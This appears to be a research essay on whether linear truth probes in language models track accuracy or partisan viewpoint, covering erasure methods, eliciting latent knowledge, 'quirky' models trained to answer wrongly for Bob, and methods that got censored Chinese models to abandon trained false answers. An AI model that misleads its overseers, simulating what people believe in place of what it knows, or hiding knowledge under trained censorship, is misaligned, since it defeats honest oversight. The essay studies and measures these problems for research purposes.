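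Faulty probes do not easily explain why the larger reversals are so selective, however. General facts kept their scores while the subject of the conversation flipped, and the scores flipped back when the speaker changed. A simple model shows how an accurate probe could produce this pattern. Suppose that the model represents several viewpoints, that viewpoint i gives a claim the probability sᵢ, and that the context c sets the weight πᵢ(c) of each viewpoint, with the weights adding up to 1. The probe reads

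score = Σ πᵢ(c) · sᵢ.

Suppose one camp rates a claim at 0.95 and the other rates it at 0.10. With equal weights, the score is 0.53. A context that gives the first camp 90% of the weight raises it to 0.87, and one that gives the second camp 90% lowers it to 0.19. If both camps rate a claim about the location of Paris at 0.97 or higher, no choice of weights can move its score below 0.97. The numbers are invented, and a real model need not average viewpoints, but if one did, we would expect context to reverse its scores only on claims the camps dispute.

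It also fits a view of chatbots called the persona selection model. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* summarises this view as holding that pretraining teaches a model a broad range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the assistant's viewpoint is still in place when the prompt is empty, so the default score for a political claim is the assistant's score.

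Different measures of a model's confidence can move in opposite directions during the same conversation, so they may not reflect a single underlying belief. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four such measures through conversations about trivia questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the confidence the model stated fell as the user kept talking, while the probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose. The probability it gave to "true" when asked to judge its own answer barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. The fourth measure was a probe trained to predict whether the model's first answer was correct and then left unchanged. Its score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again.

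Tran concludes that such measures can't all estimate one underlying confidence. That seems right, although the model could still have a single belief that each measure mixes with something else, such as fluency or repetition. The probe result held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models.

It is better to judge claim by claim whether a model has a single belief, and to use evidence beyond the probe. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the model defended a believed falsehood about 7% of the time when its truth score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. This relationship is modest, but it connects the score to behavior that lasts beyond the current sentence. If the score, the model's answers and its resistance to challenge all stay stable across contexts that add no evidence, as they mostly do for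 the location of Paris, it is reasonable to say that the model has a single belief about the claim.

For the voter fraud claim, a model with little information could score 0.5 on an empty prompt and under every persona. Another model could also score 0.5 on an empty prompt but be highly confident under each persona, scoring perhaps 0.95 as a conservative and 0.05 as a liberal.

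## Ways to separate accuracy from partisanship in a probe

Researchers cannot tell from a single probe score whether a model lacks information about a claim or represents two opposite views of it, both with confidence. They learn more by comparing scores across many claims and contexts, or by changing the probe so that partisan agreement affects it less. Most of these methods require some contested claims with reliable truth labels.

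### A regression on truth and side

With a balanced set of true and false claims from both sides, a researcher can fit

z = β₀ + β₁T + β₂S + β₃TS + error.

Here z is the probe's weighted sum before σ converts it to a probability, T is +½ for true claims and −½ for false ones, and S is +½ for left-coded claims and −½ for right-coded ones. The coefficient β₁ is the average effect of accuracy, and β₂ is the average gap between the sides at equal accuracy. The interaction β₃ measures how much better the probe separates true from false among left-coded claims than among right-coded ones.

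Suppose that true left-coded claims have an average probe score of 2, true right-coded claims average 0, and false claims from either side average −1. Then β₁ (the effect of truth) is 2, β₂ (the left–right gap) is 1 and β₃ (their interaction) is 2. Together, β₂ and β₃ show that the gap comes entirely from the true claims, so it isn't a general preference for the left. The model may have learned fewer of the facts that conservatives like to cite.

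Using z is safer than using the probability, because σ compresses scores near 0 and 1. Adding 1 to z raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but raises 0.95 only to 0.98, so a uniform partisan shift in z could look like an interaction in the probabilities. Errors on claims about the same topic also tend to be correlated, and the standard errors should allow for this.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) used a similar regression to study gender in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. They then regressed the log-odds on two scores for each profession, one for gender stereotypes and one for factual gender ("waitress" is female by definition). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.98, and a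 one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied them by 19.02. A study of contested claims would replace the stereotype score with partisan endorsement and the factual score with truth.

*In Crowd Veritas* reports a comparable analysis of people, testing whether errors in crowd workers' truth ratings depended on the worker's politics, the party linked to the statement, or the combination of the two. Only the statement's party had a significant effect, and workers overrated statements associated with the Australian Labor Party whatever their own politics. A probe's β₂ could likewise reflect a feature of the sampled statements, such as their wording.

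To check whether wording affects the result, a researcher can train a classifier on wording alone and run the same regression on its scores. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a wording-only classifier trained on city statements was right about only 35% of negated ones, so wording can push scores systematically in the wrong direction even for bland statements. Partisan claims differ much more in vocabulary than city statements do ("undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien", for example).

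Nobody seems to have published this regression for a truth probe on contested claims. The regression would also measure a lean without correcting it. Subtracting β₂S from new scores would require knowing each claim's side, and a single average correction would be wrong for topics where the lean is larger, smaller or reversed.

### Directions that track partisanship

A more ambitious remedy is to find the direction along which a model represents partisanship and remove it from the probe. Such directions are easy to find. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three chat models to write statements from the perspective of each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the outputs of the models' attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They then trained linear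 probes on these outputs to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was.

The best single head in Llama 2 7B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the voting scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. A more flexible, non-linear probe did no better. The 32 best heads together also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets (a correlation of 0.80), although the probes were trained only on politicians. Pushing activations along the same directions made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative.

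*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used tweets by members of Congress to probe the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for party affiliation. The probes had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, but passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, a logistic regression separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. Using the difference between the two parties' average activations instead gave an AUROC of only 0.715.

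Tam concludes from this gap that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. A single partisan dimension could also produce the gap, because logistic regression can adjust its weights to cancel interference from other features, such as topic, while a difference of means cannot.

In a test on 150 political prompts, Tam removed the logistic regression direction while the model wrote its completions, with uneven results. The completion of "Bernie Sanders represents" became a neutral biographical sentence, but "Medicare for All would" still led to a conservative argument, and a prompt about repealing Obamacare still led to a liberal one. Tam offers three explanations: the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

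*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a linear classifier can recover a category from activations unless every class has the same average activation, in which case none can. Removing the logistic regression direction generally leaves the two parties' averages unequal, so another linear probe could still identify the party. To prevent that, one has to remove the difference of means, even though it is the weaker classifier.

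It is also unclear what these directions represent. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam broke the congressional direction into narrower features. On 83 of 84 test prompts, the feature that contributed most to the chat model's partisan score tracked a formal style, with numbered lists and cited statistics, that Republicans used more in the tweets. Tam's and Kim's directions also concern who is speaking, whereas a truth probe could be confounded by which camp would accept the claim. To estimate a direction for that, a researcher would need claims that surveys show the camps judge differently.

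A single direction may not be enough to capture partisanship. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, one fitting method gave directions for economic equality (left-wing) and civil authority (right-wing) that had a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. A probe for a single left–right axis also became less accurate on items from political questionnaires, while the four separate probes stayed accurate.

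### What removal does to a truth probe

Let p be the partisan direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

For a linear probe, this is the same as leaving the activation alone and changing the weights to

w′ = w − (w · p)p.

Suppose activations have two entries. The first is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and the second is +1 for claims that liberals accept and −1 for claims that they reject. A probe trained on claims about cities might have weights w = (1, 1). It gives a true claim that liberals reject, (1, −1), and a false claim that they accept, (−1, 1), the same score of 0. If the partisan direction p is (0, 1), then w · p is 1, and subtracting (w · p)p from w leaves new weights of (1, 0). The true claim now scores 1 and the false one −1.

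The trouble starts when a researcher estimates p from claims whose truth is correlated with their side. If 80% of the left-coded claims and 20% of the right-coded ones are true, the average activations are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1). The difference between them, scaled to length 1, is about (0.51, 0.86), which points partly towards truth. Removing it from a perfectly accurate probe with weights of (1, 0) gives (0.74, −0.44):

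| Claim | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| True, left-coded | 1 | 0.29 |
| True, right-coded | 1 | 1.18 |
| False, left-coded | −1 | −1.18 |
| False, right-coded | −1 | −0.29 |

The attempt to remove a partisan lean has created one in a probe that had none. A better estimate can't avoid this on the same claims. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that if side is completely erased, left-coded and right-coded claims must have equal average scores, but an accurate probe must score the left-coded claims higher on average because more of them are true.

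Estimating p from a balanced set solves this part of the problem, but it does not help if the model's directions for truth and acceptance are not orthogonal. If they are 60 degrees apart, removing the acceptance direction also removes a quarter of the variance that truth produces.

Holstege and colleagues measured the damage in an experiment on gender that aimed to remove stereotypes and keep facts. The table gives the multipliers on the odds of "he" for Llama 3 8B, where 1 means no effect.

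| Method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL, which removes directions that vary with the concept | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE, which also keeps the change to the activations small | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE, their own method | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the stereotype effect, but SAL and LEACE also removed much of the factual one. SPLICE does better because it preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen label, here factual gender. However, it still changed the factual effect, raising the factual multiplier well above its original value in both Llama 2 models tested.

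For contested claims, SPLICE would have to preserve truth, so it needs truth labels, which are the hardest to get. It also would not correct the skew in the two-entry example, where true right-coded claims would still score four times as high as true left-coded ones. Holstege and colleagues also prove that an unregularised linear probe retrained after the removal makes the same predictions whichever of these methods is used. SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where researchers often use truth probes.

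Before removing anything, it is worth checking whether the probe uses the partisan direction at all. If w · p is zero, removal changes nothing. But the ordinary cosine between two directions can be a poor guide, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, demonstrate. They recommend weighting it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √[(wᵀΣw)(vᵀΣv)].

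A near-zero ordinary cosine between the truth and partisan-endorsement directions is weak evidence that a probe ignores partisanship. Suppose a model's activations have two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 30 and 1. The probe directions (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) look nearly opposite, with an ordinary cosine of −0.98. Their cosine weighted by variance is 0.80, because most of the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first entry, where they agree. Across pairs of truth datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

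### Training on many kinds of truth

Researchers can choose training data in which partisanship doesn't help the probe tell true statements from false ones, instead of subtracting partisanship afterwards. Ying and colleagues tested the general idea on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and actions that people generally consider ethical or unethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

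Two other datasets did not fit this pattern. For the first, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user who claimed relevant expertise had endorsed an answer. They kept cases where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, and matched them with cases where it did not. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's request. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. A probe trained on the second dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

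But a single linear probe trained on all of these domains together did well on each of them. So one direction does work across the domains, but training on narrower data does not recover it. That is encouraging for politics, because a model may still have a usable truth direction even if a probe fails on contested claims.

To count these directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were accurate across domains. After removing those and others shared by only some domains, they still found directions that predicted truth in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. In a separate test, they used LEACE to erase one kind of truth. Probes trained on the other kinds stayed accurate on their own data but no longer transferred to some domains, though they still transferred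 to others.

Ying and colleagues did not include partisan claims. The earlier model, with directions E for evidence and L for acceptance by liberals, suggests what including them would do. If a fraction q of the training statements are contested claims balanced across the four cells, and the rest are plain facts, the difference between the average true and the average false activation is

2E + 2(1 − q)L.

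With no contested claims, the probe is an equal blend of E and L. The weight on L falls by half if half the statements are contested, and reaches zero only if all are. Logistic regression could discard L with fewer contested claims, because relying on L would produce heavily penalized errors on them.

The labels are again the main weakness. The safest contested claims to train on would be those that public records settle, such as the share of gun deaths that are suicides, and researchers should test the probe on topics that were not in its training data. Adding the ethical statements could backfire because their labels record what most people approve of. Training on them may make the probe more sensitive to approval, which a political probe should not measure.

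### Probes with a third outcome

One way to handle claims with no settled answer is the three-way probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, which examines the activations of every token in a sentence and learns which few carry the signal. It combines three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither. If their adjusted outputs are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of outcome k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

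Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Conformal prediction then uses separate labelled statements to choose which outcomes to report, so that the reported set contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the result is inconclusive. The guarantee covers only statements like those used for calibration, so a probe calibrated on statements about cities has no guaranteed coverage on statements about elections.

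Ordinary two-way probes with the same step added still confidently classified many sentences about invented places and medicines as true or false. The three-way probe made fewer such errors and transferred better to new subjects. Its directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a claim can score low on both, as it should when there is little evidence for or against it.

Invented names are a poor substitute for political controversies, so a researcher could instead train the "neither" class on questions that specialists regard as open. The "true" and "false" classes would then need to include settled political claims, or the probe could learn to label anything about politics "neither".

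*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stability test that relabels some of the "neither" statements as true and measures how judgements of truth change. A researcher could adapt this test to political claims by relabelling one camp's unsettled claims as true. If that camp's settled falsehoods then scored higher while the other camp's did not, the probe would be generalising by camp.

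### Readings that survive a change of context

Another approach is to accept a score only if it stays roughly constant in contexts that add no evidence. For each claim, the researcher computes the range

R = max z − min z

across personas, paraphrases and languages. Scores for plain facts also vary a little, so a reasonable limit is the range that 95% of plain facts stay within. Many of the claims tested by Kozlowski and colleagues would probably fail, since changing the persona moved the linear probe's median for liberal claims by more than 3.9 units of z. The rule would then give no reading for the claims of most interest.

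Passing the test does not establish accuracy. A probe that always favoured liberals would have a range near zero. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), a study of factual judgements across languages, avoids rewarding this kind of agreement by measuring

1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English).

If a model judges 80 claims correctly in English and 68 of those correctly in another language, its consistency is 0.85. Claims it gets wrong in both languages don't raise this score. For American politics, translation may be a harder test than paraphrase, because much of the German or Japanese text about American gun laws comes from people outside both American camps. Consistency could also drop only because the model knows less in the other language.

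Paraphrases should include negations. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes trained on simple geographic statements ranked false negated statements above true ones in two pretrained models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, although other probes could decode the truth of every negated statement. Poulis and colleagues warn against relying on a single layer because the two-direction structure changes with depth.

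Strict rules also miss many true statements about ordinary facts. With a cutoff that misclassified only 1% of false statements as true, the truth direction in *Social Priors* correctly classified a median of 50% of true statements across 15 models. Raising the limit to 5% increased this to only 76%.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe may read information that plays no part in the model's answers. To test this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in", pushed the activation towards true or false, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random one. Suppose that the correct ending changes by +0.8 and −0.5, and the random one by +0.3 and −0.1. The effect specific to truth is

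[0.8 − (−0.5)] − [0.3 − (−0.1)] = 0.9.

Subtracting the change for the random ending removes any general disturbance the push causes. The average effect, in standard deviations of the leftover noise, was 0.44 for the three-way probe's true direction, 0.41 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for a difference of means.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found that a model can have several perpendicular directions whose removal makes it answer factual questions wrongly. In Qwen2.5 7B, sets of up to five directions flipped every correct answer. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the share of correct answers flipped fell from 100% with one or two directions to 27% with five. They optimised the directions to flip answers, so the high rates show that such directions exist but don't show that an ordinary truth probe would find them.

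A direction that can be used to read a property from a model's activations may not change the model's output as expected when used for steering. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B with the direction common to all their domains slightly worsened its preference for correct answers, while steering with most of the domain-specific directions improved it. Tam pushed activations along features for partisan rhetoric in a pretrained Llama and a chat model. The partisan scores of both models moved by the same amount, but the pretrained model's text became partisan while the chat model's text stayed balanced.

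Researchers who intervene on contested claims should therefore ask the model both whether the claim is true and which political camp would agree with it. If a direction represents accuracy, shifting the model's activations along it should change only the answer about truth. If it represents acceptance by liberals, the answer about the camps should change, whether or not the answer about truth does. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

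### A protocol for contested claims

A full test could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write factual claims in opposing pairs of similar strength, on several dozen topics. Survey liberals and conservatives to find out who accepts each claim, and have fact-checkers who have not seen the probe's scores label it true, false or unsettled.
2. Fill the four cells equally. About 125 claims per cell give an 80% chance of detecting a partisan gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. An interaction of the same size needs about 500 per cell.
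3. Train a probe on the labels for half the topics and test it on the rest. If it does no better than guessing, the model may not know enough for the other results to mean much.
4. Train the truth probes on plain facts and on many kinds of truth, choose layers using only those statements, and freeze the probes. Train a wording-only classifier on the same data.
5. Score the contested claims with an empty prompt, then with personas, paraphrases, negations and translations. Run the regression in each context.
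6. Estimate the direction for acceptance by liberals from half the topics, remove it from the probes, and repeat the regression on the other half. Then run the two-question intervention.

Researchers have tried parts of this approach on contested claims. Kozlowski and colleagues ran the persona comparison, but without a survey or truth labels. Canavan and colleagues had labels for both correctness and stance, but tested mainly unsupervised methods. The studies of erasure, many kinds of truth and third outcomes covered other topics.

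The rival explanations predict different results:

| What the probe tracks | True versus false (β₁) | Left versus right (β₂) | Change of persona | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | large | near zero | no effect | Scores follow the evidence even where the false version is more common in training text |
| Expert consensus | large | near zero | no effect | Differs from evidence only where specialists are wrong, and such claims are rare |
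| Frequency in training text | near zero among equally common claims | favours the camp whose claims are more common | no effect | Further training on the rarer version reverses the score |
| Agreement with liberals | near zero | large and positive | no effect | The gap disappears after removing the direction for acceptance |
| The viewpoint in use | depends on what the persona believes | changes sign | large for contested claims, small for plain facts | The model's answers change along with the score |
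| Wording | no larger than for a wording-only classifier | same as for a wording-only classifier | no effect | Paraphrases change the score |

The persona results are already evidence against each explanation on its own, except the one that the probe tracks the viewpoint in use, at least for probes that read the last token of the prompt. A mixture of explanations is more likely. For example, β₁ might stay near 2 in every context while β₂ is 0.5 with an empty prompt, 2 under a liberal persona and −1.5 under a conservative one. Such a probe would detect accuracy in every context, but how it ranked a left-coded claim against a right-coded one would depend heavily on the prompt.

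## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge on disputed questions

A truth probe is a simple attempt at a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed for much more capable AI systems. The paper describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks reassuring. The AI has to represent the swap somewhere to predict that video correctly, and the problem is to get this information out.

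An obvious approach is to add a second output, called a reporter, which reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they can see what happened, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. But two kinds of reporter would pass this training: a direct translator, which puts what the AI represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when an honest reporter matters most.

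Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues think that if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, the tolerable error rate is well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, and training another AI to point out how the labeller might be wrong. But even with perfect labels, the direct translator would only match the human simulator's score in training.

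### One simulator for each camp

The vault example has one human viewpoint to simulate, but a contested claim has at least two. A probe trained on facts about cities could therefore be a direct translator, a simulator of liberals or a simulator of conservatives. Adding contested claims to the training data would require deciding who should label them.

A panel drawn equally from both camps looks fair, but it does not train an honest reporter. Suppose that the camps disagree completely about a claim, so half the labels say "true". The average training penalty for a score of p is

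−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

When labelers split evenly on a claim, the expected log loss of a reporter that gives the claim probability p is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69. A reporter that gives the claim 0.95, because what the model has learned strongly supports it, has an expected loss of 1.52. Training on such labels therefore rewards the reporter for measuring how divided people are. If the labels come from only one camp, training rewards the reporter for simulating that camp.

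Better-informed labellers help but don't solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned a trick in the vault label the result, since that person knows more than an observer. Their counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better-informed human instead of reporting what the model knows. In politics, the equivalent would be having election officials label claims about elections and economists label claims about wages. A reporter trained on those labels could learn to simulate the specialists, which would be useful but would repeat their mistakes.

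Public records settle many political disputes, which is an advantage over the vault example. Researchers can therefore test the reporter on claims that one camp gets wrong. For claims that no record settles, they must hope that a reporter that passed this test is still honest.

Christiano and colleagues also limit the problem to unambiguously wrong answers to straightforward questions. "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" does not quite qualify, because people could disagree about how much fraud is massive. A better question is whether forged ballots changed the result in a particular state. Normative claims fall outside the problem.

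### Could researchers sort the candidates by hand?

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), is more hopeful, arguing that few features of a language model behave like truth. Representing whether a claim is true, or whether people would think so, is useful to a model, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so rarely is. A search could find one direction that gives opposite scores to statements and their denials, then a second that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If one of these directions represents truth, somebody only has to identify it. Burns expects this to take one to three bits of information, and thinks that even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

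If Burns is right, researchers need very few labeled contested claims to find the truth direction. Suppose the only candidate directions are truth, the liberal view and the conservative view. Take two false claims, that massive voter fraud occurred in 2020 and that everybody would have lower rates under the health care law. The truth direction classifies both as false, the liberal direction classifies only the second as true, and the conservative direction classifies only the first as true. Those two labels, plus a plain fact to show which end of each direction means "true", would identify the truth direction. Real scores are noisy, so researchers would need more than two claims, but perhaps dozens rather than thousands.

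Each camp's views would almost certainly be on the list, because they are about as consistent under negation as truth is. They may also be easier to find than truth, since most of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried on political statements sorted the statements by political leaning.

Burns hopes to choose between the candidate directions without labels, by using questions that only the model can answer. On these questions, a direction for what people think should give a probability of about 0.5, while a direction for the model's own knowledge should give one near 0 or 1. This test fails on contested claims because partisans are often very confident about them, so a direction for partisan opinion would also give probabilities near 0 or 1. Researchers could instead choose the direction using obscure questions on which neither camp has an opinion, and then apply it to contested claims.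 But that would work only if the model represents partisans as ignorant of obscure facts, and it might instead represent them as knowing the same facts it does.

Critics have also argued that the list could be enormous. If a model stores claims in groups, each with its own direction, one can choose which end of each direction counts as true, and any combination of choices gives opposite scores to a statement and its denial. If each of the 12 topics in the persona experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues were a group, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Most match nobody's views, so they are unlikely to be salient in a model. But truth may be just another combination, matching liberal views on some topics and conservative views on others, without a direction of its own. Researchers would then need at least one settled claim on each topic to tell which end is true, and could not tell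 on topics that have none.

### Models with a wrong answer for Bob

Researchers can test whether a probe is a direct translator by training a model to give answers that conflict with what it has learned. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) did this with 12 sets of questions and eight base models, for a total of 96 trained models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. Examples of these mistakes include accepting a sum if its first digit is one too high and assuming that a region's capital is always its largest city.

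The researchers trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob in it. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, the floor, and one that learned the right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, the ceiling. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output and gave Bob's answer.

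CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it was trained on all the data, including Bob's. This is discouraging for political questions, because unsupervised methods are meant to learn from claims that nobody can label reliably.

Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of wrong answers. They collected the probe scores from every layer into a list x for each of Alice's easy questions, and computed the average μ and covariance Σ of these lists. The alarm for a new question is its distance from what is normal,

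√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A similar detector might show that a model processes a contested claim differently from a plain fact. It would not show which side, if either, was right, and an unfamiliar topic could also trigger it.

Separating the truth from Bob's errors is much easier than separating it from a political party's positions. The models had already learned most of the relevant facts, and a light round of further training linked Bob's mistakes to his name. No large body of text defends his method of addition, whereas many texts defend a party's positions. Training that changed all the weights reduced the best method's recovery from 76% to 69%, averaged over seven of the eight base models, so how deeply a model learns the wrong answers may matter.

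### Chinese models trained to censor

Censored Chinese models are a more realistic test because their developers trained them to give false answers for political reasons. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90, grading the answers against more than 1,500 reference facts.

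Another model scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the reference facts, scored 94. The table gives the scores for the two Qwen models the researchers studied most closely.

| Method | What the researchers did | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asked the question normally | 43 | 17 |
| System prompt | Told the model to be honest or neutral | 52 | 20 |
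| Prefilled answer | Wrote the opening words of the answer | 53 | 23 |
| Honesty training | Trained the model on honest answers about other subjects | 52 | 40 |
| Steering | Pushed activations along an honesty direction | 60 | 26 |
| Plain text completion | Removed the chat format and had the model continue a document | 63 | 35 |
| Examples in the prompt | Added 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions | 66 | 26 |

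The last two methods also worked on much larger models. Plain text completion raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to 83 and cut the share of its answers containing a falsehood from 38% to 6%, though no method removed every falsehood. Asking repeatedly also helped. Over ten answers, the smaller Qwen model correctly gave 26% of the reference facts by default and 73% after honesty training. None of this training covered the censored topics, so the model must have already learned the facts.

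Casademunt and colleagues then tested ways to detect false answers. Their measure averages the share of false answers a method flags and the share of true answers it does not flag. Asking the model to check the answer, as though another model had written it, scored 86% for the larger Qwen model and 83% for the smaller one. Linear probes scored 71% for the larger model and 83% for the smaller one. On the larger model, the probe flagged 86% of the false answers but also 43% of the true ones, although the researchers had set its cutoff to flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses.

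Richer training data seems to help a lot. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., October 2026) reported that four kinds of probe trained on a large collection of true and false replies had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the same 90 questions, for every model except the smallest. These scores include only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

### Why partisan disputes are harder

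The censored facts are well documented, and they often appear in the models' answers when the context changes. The selection of questions contributed to how often they appear, because it favoured questions that produced a mix of true and false answers over questions that the model always refused.

The censorship also seems shallow. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversation weakened it, even when the conversation was unrelated to truthfulness, and so did further training on a standard set of chat examples. Once the censorship is disrupted, the model gives the documented answer. On American partisan disputes, there may be no such censorship to remove, because the pretraining text contains both camps' answers.

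In plain text completion, the prompt presented a censored Chinese AI's answer, criticised it, and ended with the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. This worked because the model associates an unbiased answer about Tiananmen Square with the documented facts. But on gun control or immigration, the same label might produce whatever writers who call themselves unbiased tend to say.

Hollinsworth and colleagues give a useful rule for deciding what a model believes when it is under pressure to say something else, which is to remove the pressure, changing as little as possible, and see how the model answers. For a censored model, the pressure comes from known training on known topics. In a partisan dispute, it is harder to tell which prompt is free of pressure. Answers to the default prompt are at least fairly stable across neutral descriptions of the asker, though stable answers can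 still be slanted. In an exploratory test on 30 highly partisan survey questions, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* measured how far models' answers were from those of Democrats. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree changed this distance by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for a conservative cue.

Researchers could use the Chinese models for a harder test by adding false claims that critics of the Chinese government often repeat and true claims that flatter it. A direct translator should reject the false claims and accept the true ones, but a simulator of a well-informed Westerner would fail the test.

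### Four kinds of answer

People may want different things when they ask what a model knows about a disputed question, such as whether raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase unemployment.

| Kind of answer | For the minimum wage | What could check it | What a single score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual estimate | The likely change in unemployment, with a range | Later employment data | The size of the change and the width of the range |
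| Report of the evidence | Which studies point which way, and how good they are | The studies | Nearly everything |
| Expert opinion | The share of economists who expect a rise | A survey of economists | How far the experts differ, and why |
| Each camp's view | The shares of liberals and conservatives who expect a rise | An opinion poll | Which camp holds which view |

A true/false score suits the first kind best, but even there it leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose one model estimates that unemployment will rise by 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 1, and another estimates a rise of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, both imply a probability of 0.84 that unemployment will rise. But the first estimate is ten times the second, and the size of the rise is probably what a legislator most wants to know. Researchers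 could recover some of this information by scoring a series of claims, such as "unemployment will rise by more than half a point".

A probe score of 0.6 could mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being true or that 60% of economists accept it. These two figures can differ, because nearly all economists may accept a claim for the same reason while each considers it only 60% likely.

It is better to ask for each kind of answer separately. A researcher could run the probe on the bare claim, then on "Most economists believe that..." and "Most conservatives believe that...", and compare the last two scores with surveys. If the score for the bare claim matched the score for one group's belief across many claims, including some that the group gets wrong, the probe would probably be simulating that group. However, a probe may respond to the claim inside the sentence and ignore the words that attribute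 it to someone. Researchers can test for this with sentences about discredited beliefs, such as "Many people once believed that the Sun orbits the Earth", which is true although the belief is false.

Normative claims need different methods, because there is no fact to elicit. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapts a survey technique called a list experiment. A model is given four statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and outputs only the number it agrees with. In other runs, the list includes a fifth statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified". If the average count rises from 2.0 to 2.6, the model agrees with the extra statement about 60% of the time.

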